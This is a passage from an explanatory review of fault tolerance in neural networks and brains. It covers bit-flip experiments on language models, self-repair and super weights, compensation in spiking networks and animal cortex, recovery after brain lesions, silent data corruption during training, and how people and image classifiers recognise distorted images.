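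This bound is usually far too high. With 1,000 units per layer, a largest weight of 0.1 and K equal to 1, it allows an error to grow 100-fold in each layer and 10²⁰-fold over ten layers. Growth that large would require every weight to be as large as the largest, and all the errors to add in the same direction. If the weights have random signs and a typical size of 0.03, most of the errors cancel. Each layer then typically multiplies the error by √1000 × 0.03, or 0.95, so after ten layers it shrinks to about 0.6 of its original size. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* replaces the largest weight with the average one, which gives a more realistic estimate for typical failures but is little help in estimating the worst ones.

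El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that no network can tolerate even one faulty unit if that unit can send any value, however large. Their bound for wrong values therefore assumes that connections, like real synapses, can carry only limited values.

### One flipped bit in three language models

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) measured how errors spread in three language models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), a DeepSeek model (about 7 billion) and a Google model (about 8.5 billion). The models answered 13 sets of test questions covering reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming. Each question had ten trials, and each trial flipped one bit at a random place in the model, either in a value it had just calculated or in a stored weight. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any change in an answer came from the flip.

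The timing of the flip mattered a lot. A language model first reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. It then produces the first token of its answer, followed by the rest one at a time. The table gives average accuracy across the three models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HumanEval, a programming test.

| When the bit flips | BoolQ, flip in a calculated value | BoolQ, flip in a weight | HumanEval, flip in a calculated value | HumanEval, flip in a weight |
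|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.0% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| At the first token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| At a later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

The largest average losses were 4.2 points on BoolQ, among multiple-choice tests, and 5 points on HumanEval, among tests that required a longer answer. The answer to a BoolQ question depends on the first token, so later flips can't change it. In a long answer, a wrong calculated value directly affects one step, while a wrong weight affects every step that follows, which is probably why flips in weights did more harm on HumanEval. Later flips look milder than they are because some came after the model had finished its program.

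A model can also seem robust because it performed poorly before it was damaged. On XCOPA, a multilingual test with two possible answers to each question, the intact models averaged 55.7%, only 5.7 points above chance, so a flip had little room to lower accuracy.

### Where errors fade

Huang and colleagues compared layers by flipping the same bit in the same kind of component, one transformer block at a time. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored 81.3% to 82.2% when the flip hit any of its first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% when it hit one of the last three. The other two models were also more vulnerable in their last three or four blocks. The difference is small but consistent, and it matches Chai and colleagues' finding that errors reaching the final layer were the most likely to change the output.

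Huang and colleagues call this effect self-correction, but it is closer to damping, since no part of the model has to detect the error. They think that nonlinear functions and residual connections bring corrupted values back towards their normal range, and that an error near the end passes through too few blocks for this to happen. Damping has limits even in the early blocks, where a random flip usually does little harm. Llama-7B's super weight is in an early block, and the rest of the model can't make up for its loss.

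Within the last block, the weakest component was the down-projection, where researchers have also found super weights. A flip in its output cut BoolQ accuracy by 7.2 points in Phi, 10.0 in DeepSeek's model and 10.4 in Google's. The most resistant component was the step that expands the list of numbers before the down-projection shortens it again. Huang and colleagues conclude that expanding the list spreads an error thinly, while compressing it concentrates the error. A simpler explanation may be that the down-projection's output goes straight into the residual path, whereas a wrong value in the expanded list must first pass through the down-projection, whose weights are mostly small.

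Averages again hid weak points. Flipping a bit in the key-value cache lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. But flips in Phi's layer 9 cache lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 73.3%, while flips in the layer 8 cache lowered it only to 82.5%. Huang and colleagues do not establish why.

Some tokens are critical too. For one school mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Phi still got the right answer almost every time at most of these positions, but at two it failed in up to 10% of trials. Other problems had similar critical points. The critical tokens may be numbers that the rest of the calculation uses, whereas the model can easily recover from a wrong "the". Once a wrong token is in the answer, the model uses it to generate the tokens that follow, so damping within the layers no longer helps.

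Huang and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts version of Phi. Flips in calculated values did about as much harm as in the ordinary version, but flips in weights did less. While the models were reading the prompt, a flipped weight lowered the mixture-of-experts model's score by 0.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on BoolQ, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 for the ordinary model. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on these tests, and a wrong weight in an idle expert has no effect. An error in the router, which chooses the experts, can do severe damage, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

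This advantage applies to a single flip. The mixture-of-experts model has 41.9 billion weights, 11 times as many as the ordinary one. If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, it will have about 11 times as many flips in the same period, which more than cancels its advantage.

### One bit position out of sixteen

The models stored their numbers in float16, which has 16 bits. Huang and colleagues flipped each position separately in values that Phi calculated while reading BoolQ prompts. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, a loss of 21.21 points. A random flip hits this bit one time in 16. If flips in all the other positions were harmless, the mean loss from a random flip would be

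21.21 / 16 = 1.33 points.

The measured mean loss was 84.00 − 82.71, or 1.29 points. Nearly all the average harm therefore comes from one bit position.

The agreement is partly coincidental. Accuracy for the other 15 positions ranged from 80.46% to 92.89%, so a fault in at least one of them also lowered accuracy. The upper figure is far above the fault-free score and may be a misprint. But a position that lowers accuracy by 3.54 points adds only 0.22 points to the mean loss, so the top exponent bit would still account for most of it.

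The score of 62.79% is an average that could arise in different ways. The answer to about 62% of BoolQ's questions is "yes", so a damaged model that always answered "yes" would score about the same. So would a model that gave no usable answer in a quarter of the trials and was unharmed in the rest. The second possibility fits Chai and colleagues' experiments better, because flipping the top exponent bit caused silent errors in about 24% of their runs.

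Two flips in the same weight are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit, so they should do roughly twice the harm. Phi averaged 65.5% over all 13 tests when intact, 64.0% after one flip in a weight and 61.9% after two. The loss from two flips was 3.6 points, slightly more than double the 1.6 points lost from one.

### Self-repair in language models

Damping only weakens an error, whereas in self-repair the intact parts of the network replace some of what a lost part contributed. This compensation happens within the same calculation, without any change to the weights.

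In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a clear case of immediate compensation in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads normally copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little took over, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%.

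In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. They named this the "hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. The model's developers had not used dropout, so it had not learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

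The second kind of compensation doesn't require a spare copy. Suppose the early layers give the right word a score of 10, and a late layer always removes 40% of the score, leaving 6. If an ablation cuts the early score to 5, the late layer removes only 2, leaving 3. The early score has fallen by 5 but the final score by only 3, which looks like partial repair even though the late layer has followed the same rule.

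Self-repair is usually incomplete. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. Later layers typically restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and these layers sometimes overcorrected. The final normalisation step divides the values passing through the network by their overall size, so if removing a head reduces that size, the step scales up everything that remains. This could restore up to about 30% of a head's lost effect.

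Self-repair makes ablation experiments harder to interpret. If removing a part does little harm, the part may be unimportant, or other parts may have compensated for it. Removing the part together with its suspected backup can tell these cases apart, because the interaction measure γ is positive if the backup compensated.

### Spiking networks that rebalance themselves

Networks of neurons could in principle compensate just as quickly. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) illustrates this with two simulated units that each fire 150 times a second to represent a signal of 300. Another part of the brain reads the signal by adding the two rates. If one unit dies, the sum drops to 150 unless the other doubles its rate.

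The surviving unit compensates automatically because of how the two are connected. The incoming signal excites both units, and a spike from either one inhibits both. Each unit's voltage therefore tracks the difference between the signal and the network's current estimate of it, and the unit fires when the difference becomes too large. After the other unit dies, the survivor receives less inhibition, so it reaches its threshold sooner and fires twice as often, without any synapse needing to change.

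Barrett and colleagues describe the ideal firing rates as those that minimise

(x − x̂)² + β(r₁² + r₂²),

where x is the signal, r₁ and r₂ are the firing rates, x̂ is their sum and β sets the cost of firing. The best rate is x/(2 + β) for each of two units, or x/(1 + β) for a lone survivor. With x at 300 and β at 0.01, the estimate falls only from 298.5 to 297.0 when one unit dies.

The same principle works in larger networks, which are called balanced because inhibition closely matches excitation. Barrett and colleagues simulated a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units. It still represented its signal accurately after losing three quarters of the excitatory units, and after losing three quarters of the inhibitory ones as well.

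Barrett and colleagues call the limit of this compensation the recovery boundary. In another simulation, 32 units represented two signals that swung between positive and negative values. Removing a selected quarter of the units did no harm, but removing a selected half made the network temporarily lose track of one signal. To push the estimate of that signal in the negative direction, the remaining units would have needed negative firing rates, which are impossible. The network withstood much larger losses when units were removed at random, but it tolerated less damage when units had a maximum firing rate, as real neurons do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some brain diseases may start to cause symptoms only at the recovery boundary.

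Calaim, Dehmelt and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks*, explain this tolerance geometrically. Two signals can be drawn as a point on a plane, surrounded by a polygon with one side for each unit. When the network's estimate drifts into a side, the unit for that side fires and pushes the estimate back inside. With four units, the polygon is a square, and losing a unit leaves one side open. With 21 units, it is almost a circle, and the neighbouring sides nearly close the gap left by a lost unit.

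Making a unit harder to excite moves its side of the polygon outwards, and the neighbouring sides take over its role. But the other units can't compensate when a unit becomes easier to excite and its side moves inwards, so a single overactive unit can bias the estimate, however many healthy ones there are. Similarly, in the image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, training with dropout gave little protection against a single enormous weight.

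Extra units can even make the network more fragile. If every unit's voltage is slightly noisy, the sides of the polygon jitter, and the more sides there are, the more likely one is to move far inwards. If the polygon becomes too narrow, a spike can push the estimate out through the opposite side, which triggers another spike there. Calaim and colleagues compare the resulting flood of useless spikes to an epileptic seizure. A wider polygon prevents these spikes but allows larger errors.

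These networks rebalance because their designers chose connections that make them do so. Simulated networks don't generally rebalance. Calaim and colleagues show that a more conventional network of 1,000 units, trained to produce an oscillation, fails quickly under small disturbances.

Inhibition may also protect a circuit in a cruder way. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2021) simulated a moth's sense of smell, in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons carry signals in parallel between two regions. The simulated injuries weakened the signals without silencing them, as swellings in damaged nerve fibres do. Networks with more inhibitory units responded more strongly to odours after the injury, but also had more background activity. Delahunt and colleagues suggest that the loss of inhibition partly cancels the loss of excitation. If both fall by the same percentage, this can't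 be the whole explanation, because the difference between them falls by that percentage too. But swellings weaken rapid firing more than slow firing, so the losses may be unequal.

### One extra spike

Living cortex seems sensitive to small amounts of extra excitation. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles signals from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to.

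If each of those 28 spikes caused another 28, there would be 784 after two steps and almost 22,000 after three. Healthy cortex does not have a seizure whenever a neuron fires, so something, presumably inhibition, must soon stop the growth. But the extra spike has already changed which neurons fire and when. London and colleagues calculate that this amplification makes neurons' voltages fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, which this noise affects less than it does the exact timing of spikes. If so, the cortex tolerates the disturbance without having to correct it.

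The result supports Calaim and colleagues' prediction that cortex is sensitive to excitation, but it fits their mechanism less well. In their networks, an overactive unit makes similar units fire less, while London and colleagues found that a single spike raised the firing rate of the surrounding network. Both could be true if firing falls only among the neurons most similar to the one that fired.

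### Damage on one side or both

One side of the brain can restore lost activity in the other. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence one side of the premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements, in mice. Activity that encoded the planned movement soon returned, but not when they silenced both sides. Each side could also maintain the plan by itself after they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two sides of the brain.

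A follow-up, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* by Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), found large differences between animals. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds and then licked left or right to report it. They were correct in 83.9% of normal trials and 77.3% of trials in which the experimenters briefly silenced one side. Guessing would give 50%.

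The loss averaged 6.6 points, but the mice ranged between two extremes. In some, each hemisphere kept its memory of the choice while the other was silenced, and the silenced one recovered afterwards. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the memory on the right, and neither side recovered. Both hemispheres had held the same information beforehand, so the second copy protected the memory only if it could survive without the first.

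Training could change which hemisphere depended on the other. The mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the dependence tended to reverse. Their analysis suggests that how strongly the hemispheres influence each other also varies from moment to moment. This would allow an intact hemisphere to limit the influence of a disturbed one and later help it recover.

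In people, damage on both sides of the brain is often much worse than damage on one. For example, the patient HM developed profound memory loss in the 1950s after a surgeon removed his hippocampus on both sides. Removing it on one side usually has much milder effects. But a two-sided operation also removes about twice as much tissue, so this comparison can't show whether location matters independently of the amount removed.

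*Why bilateral damage is worse than unilateral damage to the brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) compares two groups of patients with damage to the front parts of the temporal lobes, which help store the meanings of words and objects. Patients with semantic dementia lose some of this tissue on both sides and do badly on tests of meaning. Most epilepsy patients who have lost all of it on one side score in the normal range, although they take two to three times as long as healthy people. The two groups' total losses are roughly similar, but nobody has matched them exactly.

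Schapiro and colleagues therefore used a network whose damage they could control. It learned to link the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects through two groups of units, one representing each side of the brain. They cut the same total number of connections either on one side or evenly across both. Two-sided damage lowered accuracy much faster, and even disconnecting one side completely had a fairly small effect.

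Their explanation is that damage both distorts the signals from one side and makes them weaker. In a simplified network, let a be the fraction of connections that survive on the left and b the fraction on the right. An object's name and its picture should produce the same pattern of activity, and a similarity score runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. Damage lowers the left side's similarity from 1 to a, and the right side's to b. It also reduces each side's influence on the overall pattern in proportion to a or b. The overall similarity is therefore

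(a² + b²) / (a + b).

| Share of all connections cut | Similarity if all the cuts are on one side | Similarity if the cuts are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A partly damaged side can do more harm than one that has lost all its connections, because it still sends distorted signals. When one side is fully disconnected, the other determines the pattern alone. Similarity is lowest when about 59% of the damaged side's connections are gone, then rises as more are lost.

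Simulations of the simplified network closely followed this curve. In the fuller network, where units on the same side also influence one another, similarity fell as one-sided damage increased, without the curve's late rise, but it stayed well above its level after equal two-sided damage.

Schapiro and colleagues also ran the intact network and left some units out only when they compared the patterns. Whether those units came from one side or both made no reliable difference, so the two sides were not spare copies of each other. One-sided damage is milder in these networks because it confines the distortion to one side, whose influence also shrinks. This may partly explain why removing a malfunctioning hemisphere can help a child with epilepsy.

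Experiments on living brains can't separate the location of damage from its amount so neatly. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* (2018), a preliminary study in macaques, reports that performance improved about eight weeks after a frontal lesion on one side. The monkeys recovered only weakly from a second lesion on the other side, but that lesion also increased the total damage.

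The advantage of one-sided damage depends on both sides doing similar work. If one hemisphere handles most of a function, as the left usually does for language, damage confined to it can be worse than the same amount spread over both. Schapiro and colleagues expect their explanation to apply within a hemisphere too, because nearby neurons are more connected to one another than to distant ones. A compact lesion in a large area that handles one function should then do less harm than the same loss scattered across it. If so, simulations that remove units at random may overstate the harm from a compact lesion in such an area, though not from one in a bottleneck such as the brainstem.

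## Recovery by relearning, and faults that strike during training

Intact parts of a brain or a network can compensate for damage immediately, but a brain can also keep recovering for weeks or months by changing its synapses. A deployed artificial network usually has fixed weights, so it stays damaged until somebody repairs it. During training, however, the weights change, so a brief fault can have a lasting effect on them.

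### Thirty-four neurons in a map of sounds

Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, killed a few dozen chosen neurons in the auditory cortex of living mice and followed the surrounding neurons for nine days. They played each mouse 34 short sounds, ten times each, and recorded which neurons responded. Only 10% to 14% did, and from day to day some of these stopped responding while others started. The similarities between responses to different sounds were much more stable. Two sounds that produced similar activity at the start generally still did so days later. Noda and colleagues call this pattern of similarities the representational map and measured it by correlating the neurons' responses to every pair of sounds.

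On the sixth day, they used a laser to kill an average of 34.1 sound-responsive neurons in each of ten mice, about 3% of the neurons they had imaged. They left these neurons out of the earlier measurements, so any change in the map had to come from the surviving neurons. A day later, the survivors responded less reliably and to a narrower range of sounds, which disturbed the map. The map returned to normal within three days of the damage.

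In ten other mice, killing about 35 neurons that had not responded to the sounds barely affected the map. The 3% figure therefore understates the damage in the first group. If about one neuron in eight responds, the 34 neurons killed in that group were roughly a quarter of the responsive ones in view, while a random 3% would have included only about four responsive neurons.

The map recovered mainly because previously unresponsive neurons began to respond, often to the same sounds that the most responsive neurons had responded to before the damage. Noda and colleagues suggest that inhibition had been suppressing these neurons. The total number of responsive neurons hardly changed, because some surviving neurons stopped responding. Individual neurons' responses, however, were still unusually narrow nine days later, and the set of responsive neurons was changing faster than before.

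Noda and colleagues conclude that the map is stable because the cortex keeps repairing it, rather than because it contains spare copies. The rapid disturbance after a fairly small loss supports this. But the mice only listened to the sounds, so the experiment can't show whether their hearing got worse and then better. The best evidence that the map matters for behaviour comes from earlier work, in which the map predicted how mice generalise from one sound to another.

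Losing inhibitory neurons had longer-lasting effects. When Noda and colleagues killed a similar number of them in six more mice, the map took more than five days to recover. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in a region that controls song disrupted songbirds' singing for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as before, although some of their brain activity was still abnormal.

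### Sudden silencing of a region the skill can do without

A brain region can look more important than it is if it is silenced and tested before the brain has had several days to readjust. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex, at least when tested 5 to 10 days later. But when they temporarily silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug, all five rats did badly. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after that it pressed the lever as well as ever, without any practice in between. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began when an injection accidentally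 damaged a rat's brain.

Zebra finches showed the same contrast. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region thought to set the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif on both sides, adult birds produced something like the babbling of young birds. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds sang almost normally once they resumed singing two days later.

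Recordings from HVC suggest why. Immediately after a lesion to Nif on one side, HVC's background activity fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The song returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing returned to normal by the third. These results come from only four birds, because four of the 11 attempted lesions destroyed enough of Nif.

Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity slowed and often stopped partway along the chain. The chain worked again once each neuron had adjusted its threshold to restore its usual firing rate. Real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered. Other mechanisms could explain this too, but HVC apparently needs Nif's input to stay active, not to get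 information about the song.

Recovery from damage to HVC itself seems to require relearning. In *Auditory-Dependent Vocal Recovery in Adult Male Zebra Finches*, Thompson, Wu and colleagues found that birds recovered their song about a week after losing part of HVC, but the recovery depended on hearing. Presumably a bird has to compare its singing with the song it remembers.

Permanent lesions can mislead as well. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the lost region was never directly involved, or because another region has taken over. Ablating part of an artificial network is more like suddenly silencing a brain region, since the remaining weights have no chance to readjust. If the network's performance collapses, the rest of it depended on the missing part, but retraining might remove that dependence.

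### Slow and sudden damage

If a brain needs days to readjust, it should tolerate slow damage better than the same amount of sudden damage. The best-known evidence in people comes from low-grade gliomas, brain tumours that usually grow over years. Surgeons have removed large areas of brain along with these tumours without causing detectable lasting deficits, while a stroke in a similar place can be disabling.

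The brain can move functions away from a slow-growing tumour. During an operation, surgeons can test whether a patient needs a point on the cortex by briefly disrupting it with a weak current. *Neuroplasticity*, a review of research on gliomas, reports that some points that were critical in a patient's first operation were no longer critical in a second. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* describes a case in which the area controlling movement shifted backwards across the central sulcus, the groove that normally forms its rear border.

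Comparing tumours with strokes probably exaggerates the benefit of slow damage. Surgeons use an electric current to find critical tissue and leave it in place, whereas a stroke can destroy it. Ordinary examinations may also miss subtle deficits. The University of Gothenburg's *Cognitive decline after treatment of slow-growing brain tumor* reports that many patients had measurable problems in the first year after treatment, such as difficulty shifting their attention. Some of these problems may come from radiotherapy or chemotherapy rather than surgery.

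Animal experiments allow a fairer comparison, because experimenters can remove the same tissue in one operation or two. Animals generally recover better after two operations, according to Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2012) in *The effect of temporal pattern of injury on disability in learning networks*. They reproduced the effect in a small artificial network that kept learning as it lost units. The network's worst error was lower when it lost them one at a time.

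A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each lost unit causes one error, and the network can correct one error every 20 steps. If it loses 30 units at once, it has 30 errors to correct. If it loses one unit every 30 steps, it corrects each error before the next one appears and never has more than one.

Sudden damage can also prevent recovery. In one version of the simulation, learning almost stopped whenever the network made more than 25 errors, on the assumption that severe damage also impairs learning. The network then never recovered from losing 30 units at once, but it did recover when it lost them 30 steps apart. Because the threshold was built into the simulation, this result isn't evidence that brains have one. Slow damage didn't always produce a gradual decline. When the network lost a unit every ten steps, it withstood the first 20 losses and then suddenly got worse.

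Recovery after a stroke may also be limited because the surviving regions already specialise in other tasks and have little capacity for new ones. Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain*, built an artificial network that accounts for both the specific deficits of stroke and the mild effects of a slow tumour. The outcome depended on how the network's parts were connected, how they learned from experience and how quickly the damage occurred. Keidel and colleagues see this as support for an updated version of Lashley's view, because an intact region's ability to take over depends on its connections and history.

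Most recovery from stroke happens early, and it is often incomplete. In a Danish study of about 1,200 patients, published in 1995, 95% had reached their best level of everyday function within 12.5 weeks. In 2003, Kwakkel and colleagues reported on 102 patients who had a limp, paralysed arm after a stroke. Six months after the stroke, 38% had regained some dexterity, but only about 12% had recovered fully. Otchy and colleagues suggest that part of the early improvement comes from distant regions readjusting to the loss of input, as HVC did. This readjustment can't replace information that only the dead tissue held. Patients also learn to work around a deficit, for example by using the other hand, so they may manage better at home even if the damaged function hasn't returned.

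### Reloading and retraining a network

A network with fixed weights doesn't heal, but its operators can restore it exactly from an intact copy, and nothing comparable exists for a brain. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second can load in about three seconds. But reloading doesn't help for long if a defective chip keeps corrupting the weights, and the copy has the same weak points as the original, including any super weight.

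Retraining is useful when the lost parts can't be restored, for instance because engineers have pruned them. In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) removed 50 filters (small groups of weights that detect visual patterns) from the first layer of an image classifier. Their method needed ten passes through the training data and gave better accuracy than the conventional method, which alternates between removing a unit and retraining and needed 70 passes.

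It relies on the fact that a network is sensitive to very few of the possible changes to its weights. If a small change has size cᵢ along direction i, and λᵢ is the network's sensitivity in that direction, the squared change in the output is approximately

c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + cₙ²λₙ.

In the image classifier, fewer than one direction in 10,000 had a sensitivity above the cutoff that Raghavan and colleagues chose. The classifier's accuracy was 91% before any damage. Small random changes to the weights left it at 88% to 91%, while a selected change of the same size cut it to 13%. The recovery method gradually reduces the unwanted weights to zero while adjusting the others to keep the output as stable as possible. This requires knowing in advance which weights will be removed, so the method suits planned pruning better than a sudden fault.

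Retraining can also repair much of the harm from losing a super weight. In a small experiment on OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, setting the super weight to zero raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean". The experimenter then trained only a correction to one row of the matrix that had contained the super weight. After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen to 25.2 and the model placed Tokyo in Japan. This recovered about 93% of the lost performance, measured by the logarithm of perplexity, although perplexity was still 45% higher than in the intact model.

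The correction changed dozens of weights rather than simply restoring the missing one, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model considerably worse. The changes were all in one row of the matrix, so they affected only one output, the one that the super weight had fed into. The correction probably rebuilt the usual enormous value there from many inputs instead of one, much as other neurons took over from the dead ones in the mouse cortex.

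As a repair, this training has little advantage over reloading the weight, because it used the intact model's predictions as its target. It is more useful as evidence that the model doesn't need that particular weight, provided other weights can be trained to compensate for its loss.

### When a fault becomes part of the weights

One advantage of fixed weights is that a momentary calculation error can't change them. The error may spoil the current answer, but the model will be intact for the next user. During training, the same error can alter the weights and affect everything the model does afterwards.

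Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the prediction error, or loss. Finally, an optimiser updates the weights.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications during training. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each on a single GPU, using the bfloat16 format. In tests of every bit position on the smallest model, only flips in exponent bits, not sign or fraction bits, had a measurable effect. Some of these raised the loss, and flips in the top three exponent bits produced "not a number" values.

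Most faults in the forward pass caused a brief disturbance or none. Faults in the backward pass did more harm because they corrupted the gradient directly. The gradient's overall size was normally about 2, but in some runs it jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity.

Training programs usually limit such jumps by clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps the update small, but the update can still be wrong because one corrupted number can make up nearly all of the clipped gradient. If the overall size is infinite, clipping reduces every number in the gradient to zero, and the model learns nothing from that step's data. When thousands of chips combine their gradients, a fault in one chip could waste the step's work for all of them, though Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

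Without clipping, a single fault could stop learning permanently. Apart from a small correction, their optimiser changes each weight in proportion to

m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a tiny constant. A gradient of 10²⁵ fits within the range of bfloat16, but its square does not. The fault can therefore make v infinite while m stays finite, and the weight then stops changing.

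Every faulty run in their comparison of different calculations ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even when the loss was about the same. Those weights aren't necessarily worse, since training from another random starting point also changes the weights, and the result may work equally well. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports similar drift on machines with real defects, where the loss during initial training stayed close to normal. During fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, some of those machines caused sudden jumps in the loss that sometimes ruined the weights completely. The size of the first disturbance can be a poor guide to the lasting harm. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates.

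In a longer test, Altenbernd and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps and affected one of the two most vulnerable calculations. In some runs, a detector checked for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and the gradient, and the program repeated any step the detector flagged.

| Weights in the model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
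|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

For the smallest model, the increase in loss corresponds to about 12% higher perplexity. The unprotected runs finished with roughly the loss that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Detection added only about 1% to the running time. The usual remedy, returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model), can discard much more work.

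Repeating a step worked so well partly because the experimenters switched the fault off for the second attempt. A permanently defective chip might make the same mistake again. The faults were also far more frequent than in real training.

Real faults may also occur in different places. Altenbernd and colleagues note that checks on matrix multiplications missed most of the errors in the earlier study of defective machines, which suggests that those errors arose elsewhere in the chips.

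## Noise and corruption in the images that people and networks see

An intact brain or network can still fail because its input is poor. Fog, a cheap camera or heavy compression can hide what an image shows. In 2018, people recognised objects in degraded images much better than networks did. The best networks have since caught up with people who get only a brief look, but the networks fail on different images from the ones people get wrong. Tiny changes designed to mislead a network can also do far more harm than random noise.

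### People against three networks in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three well-known image classifiers on distorted photographs. The twelve kinds of distortion included random noise, blur and reduced contrast, most of them at several strengths. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The classifiers had learned 1,000 narrower categories, which the experimenters matched to the 16 by adding up probabilities, for example those for all the breeds of dog. Plotting accuracy against the strength of the distortion gives a degradation curve, much like Lashley's curves for lesions.

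The experimenters kept the exposure short to make the comparison fairer. These classifiers process an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last, while the brain's later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones. A brief exposure followed by a patch of noise limits this feedback, so the curves probably understate how well people can do with more time.

People and classifiers did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better when images were noisy, blurred or rotated. The classifiers' mistakes were also more uniform. As noise increased, people's answers stayed spread across the categories, but one classifier, ResNet-152, called almost everything a bottle. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier account of some of these experiments, suggests that networks may treat noise as part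 of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new network on each distortion. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, so the images still contained enough information to identify the objects. But this skill rarely carried over to other distortions. To people, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) looks much like uniform noise (which makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker), but a network trained on the first did no better than guessing on the second.

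Networks trained on eight distortions at once learned to handle those, but scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

### Larger training sets and unfamiliar distortions

Three years later, most of the gap in accuracy had closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. More training data made the biggest difference. The standard networks had learned from about a million images, and others from 14 million to 940 million. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on blurred images, sketches, silhouettes, outlines, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

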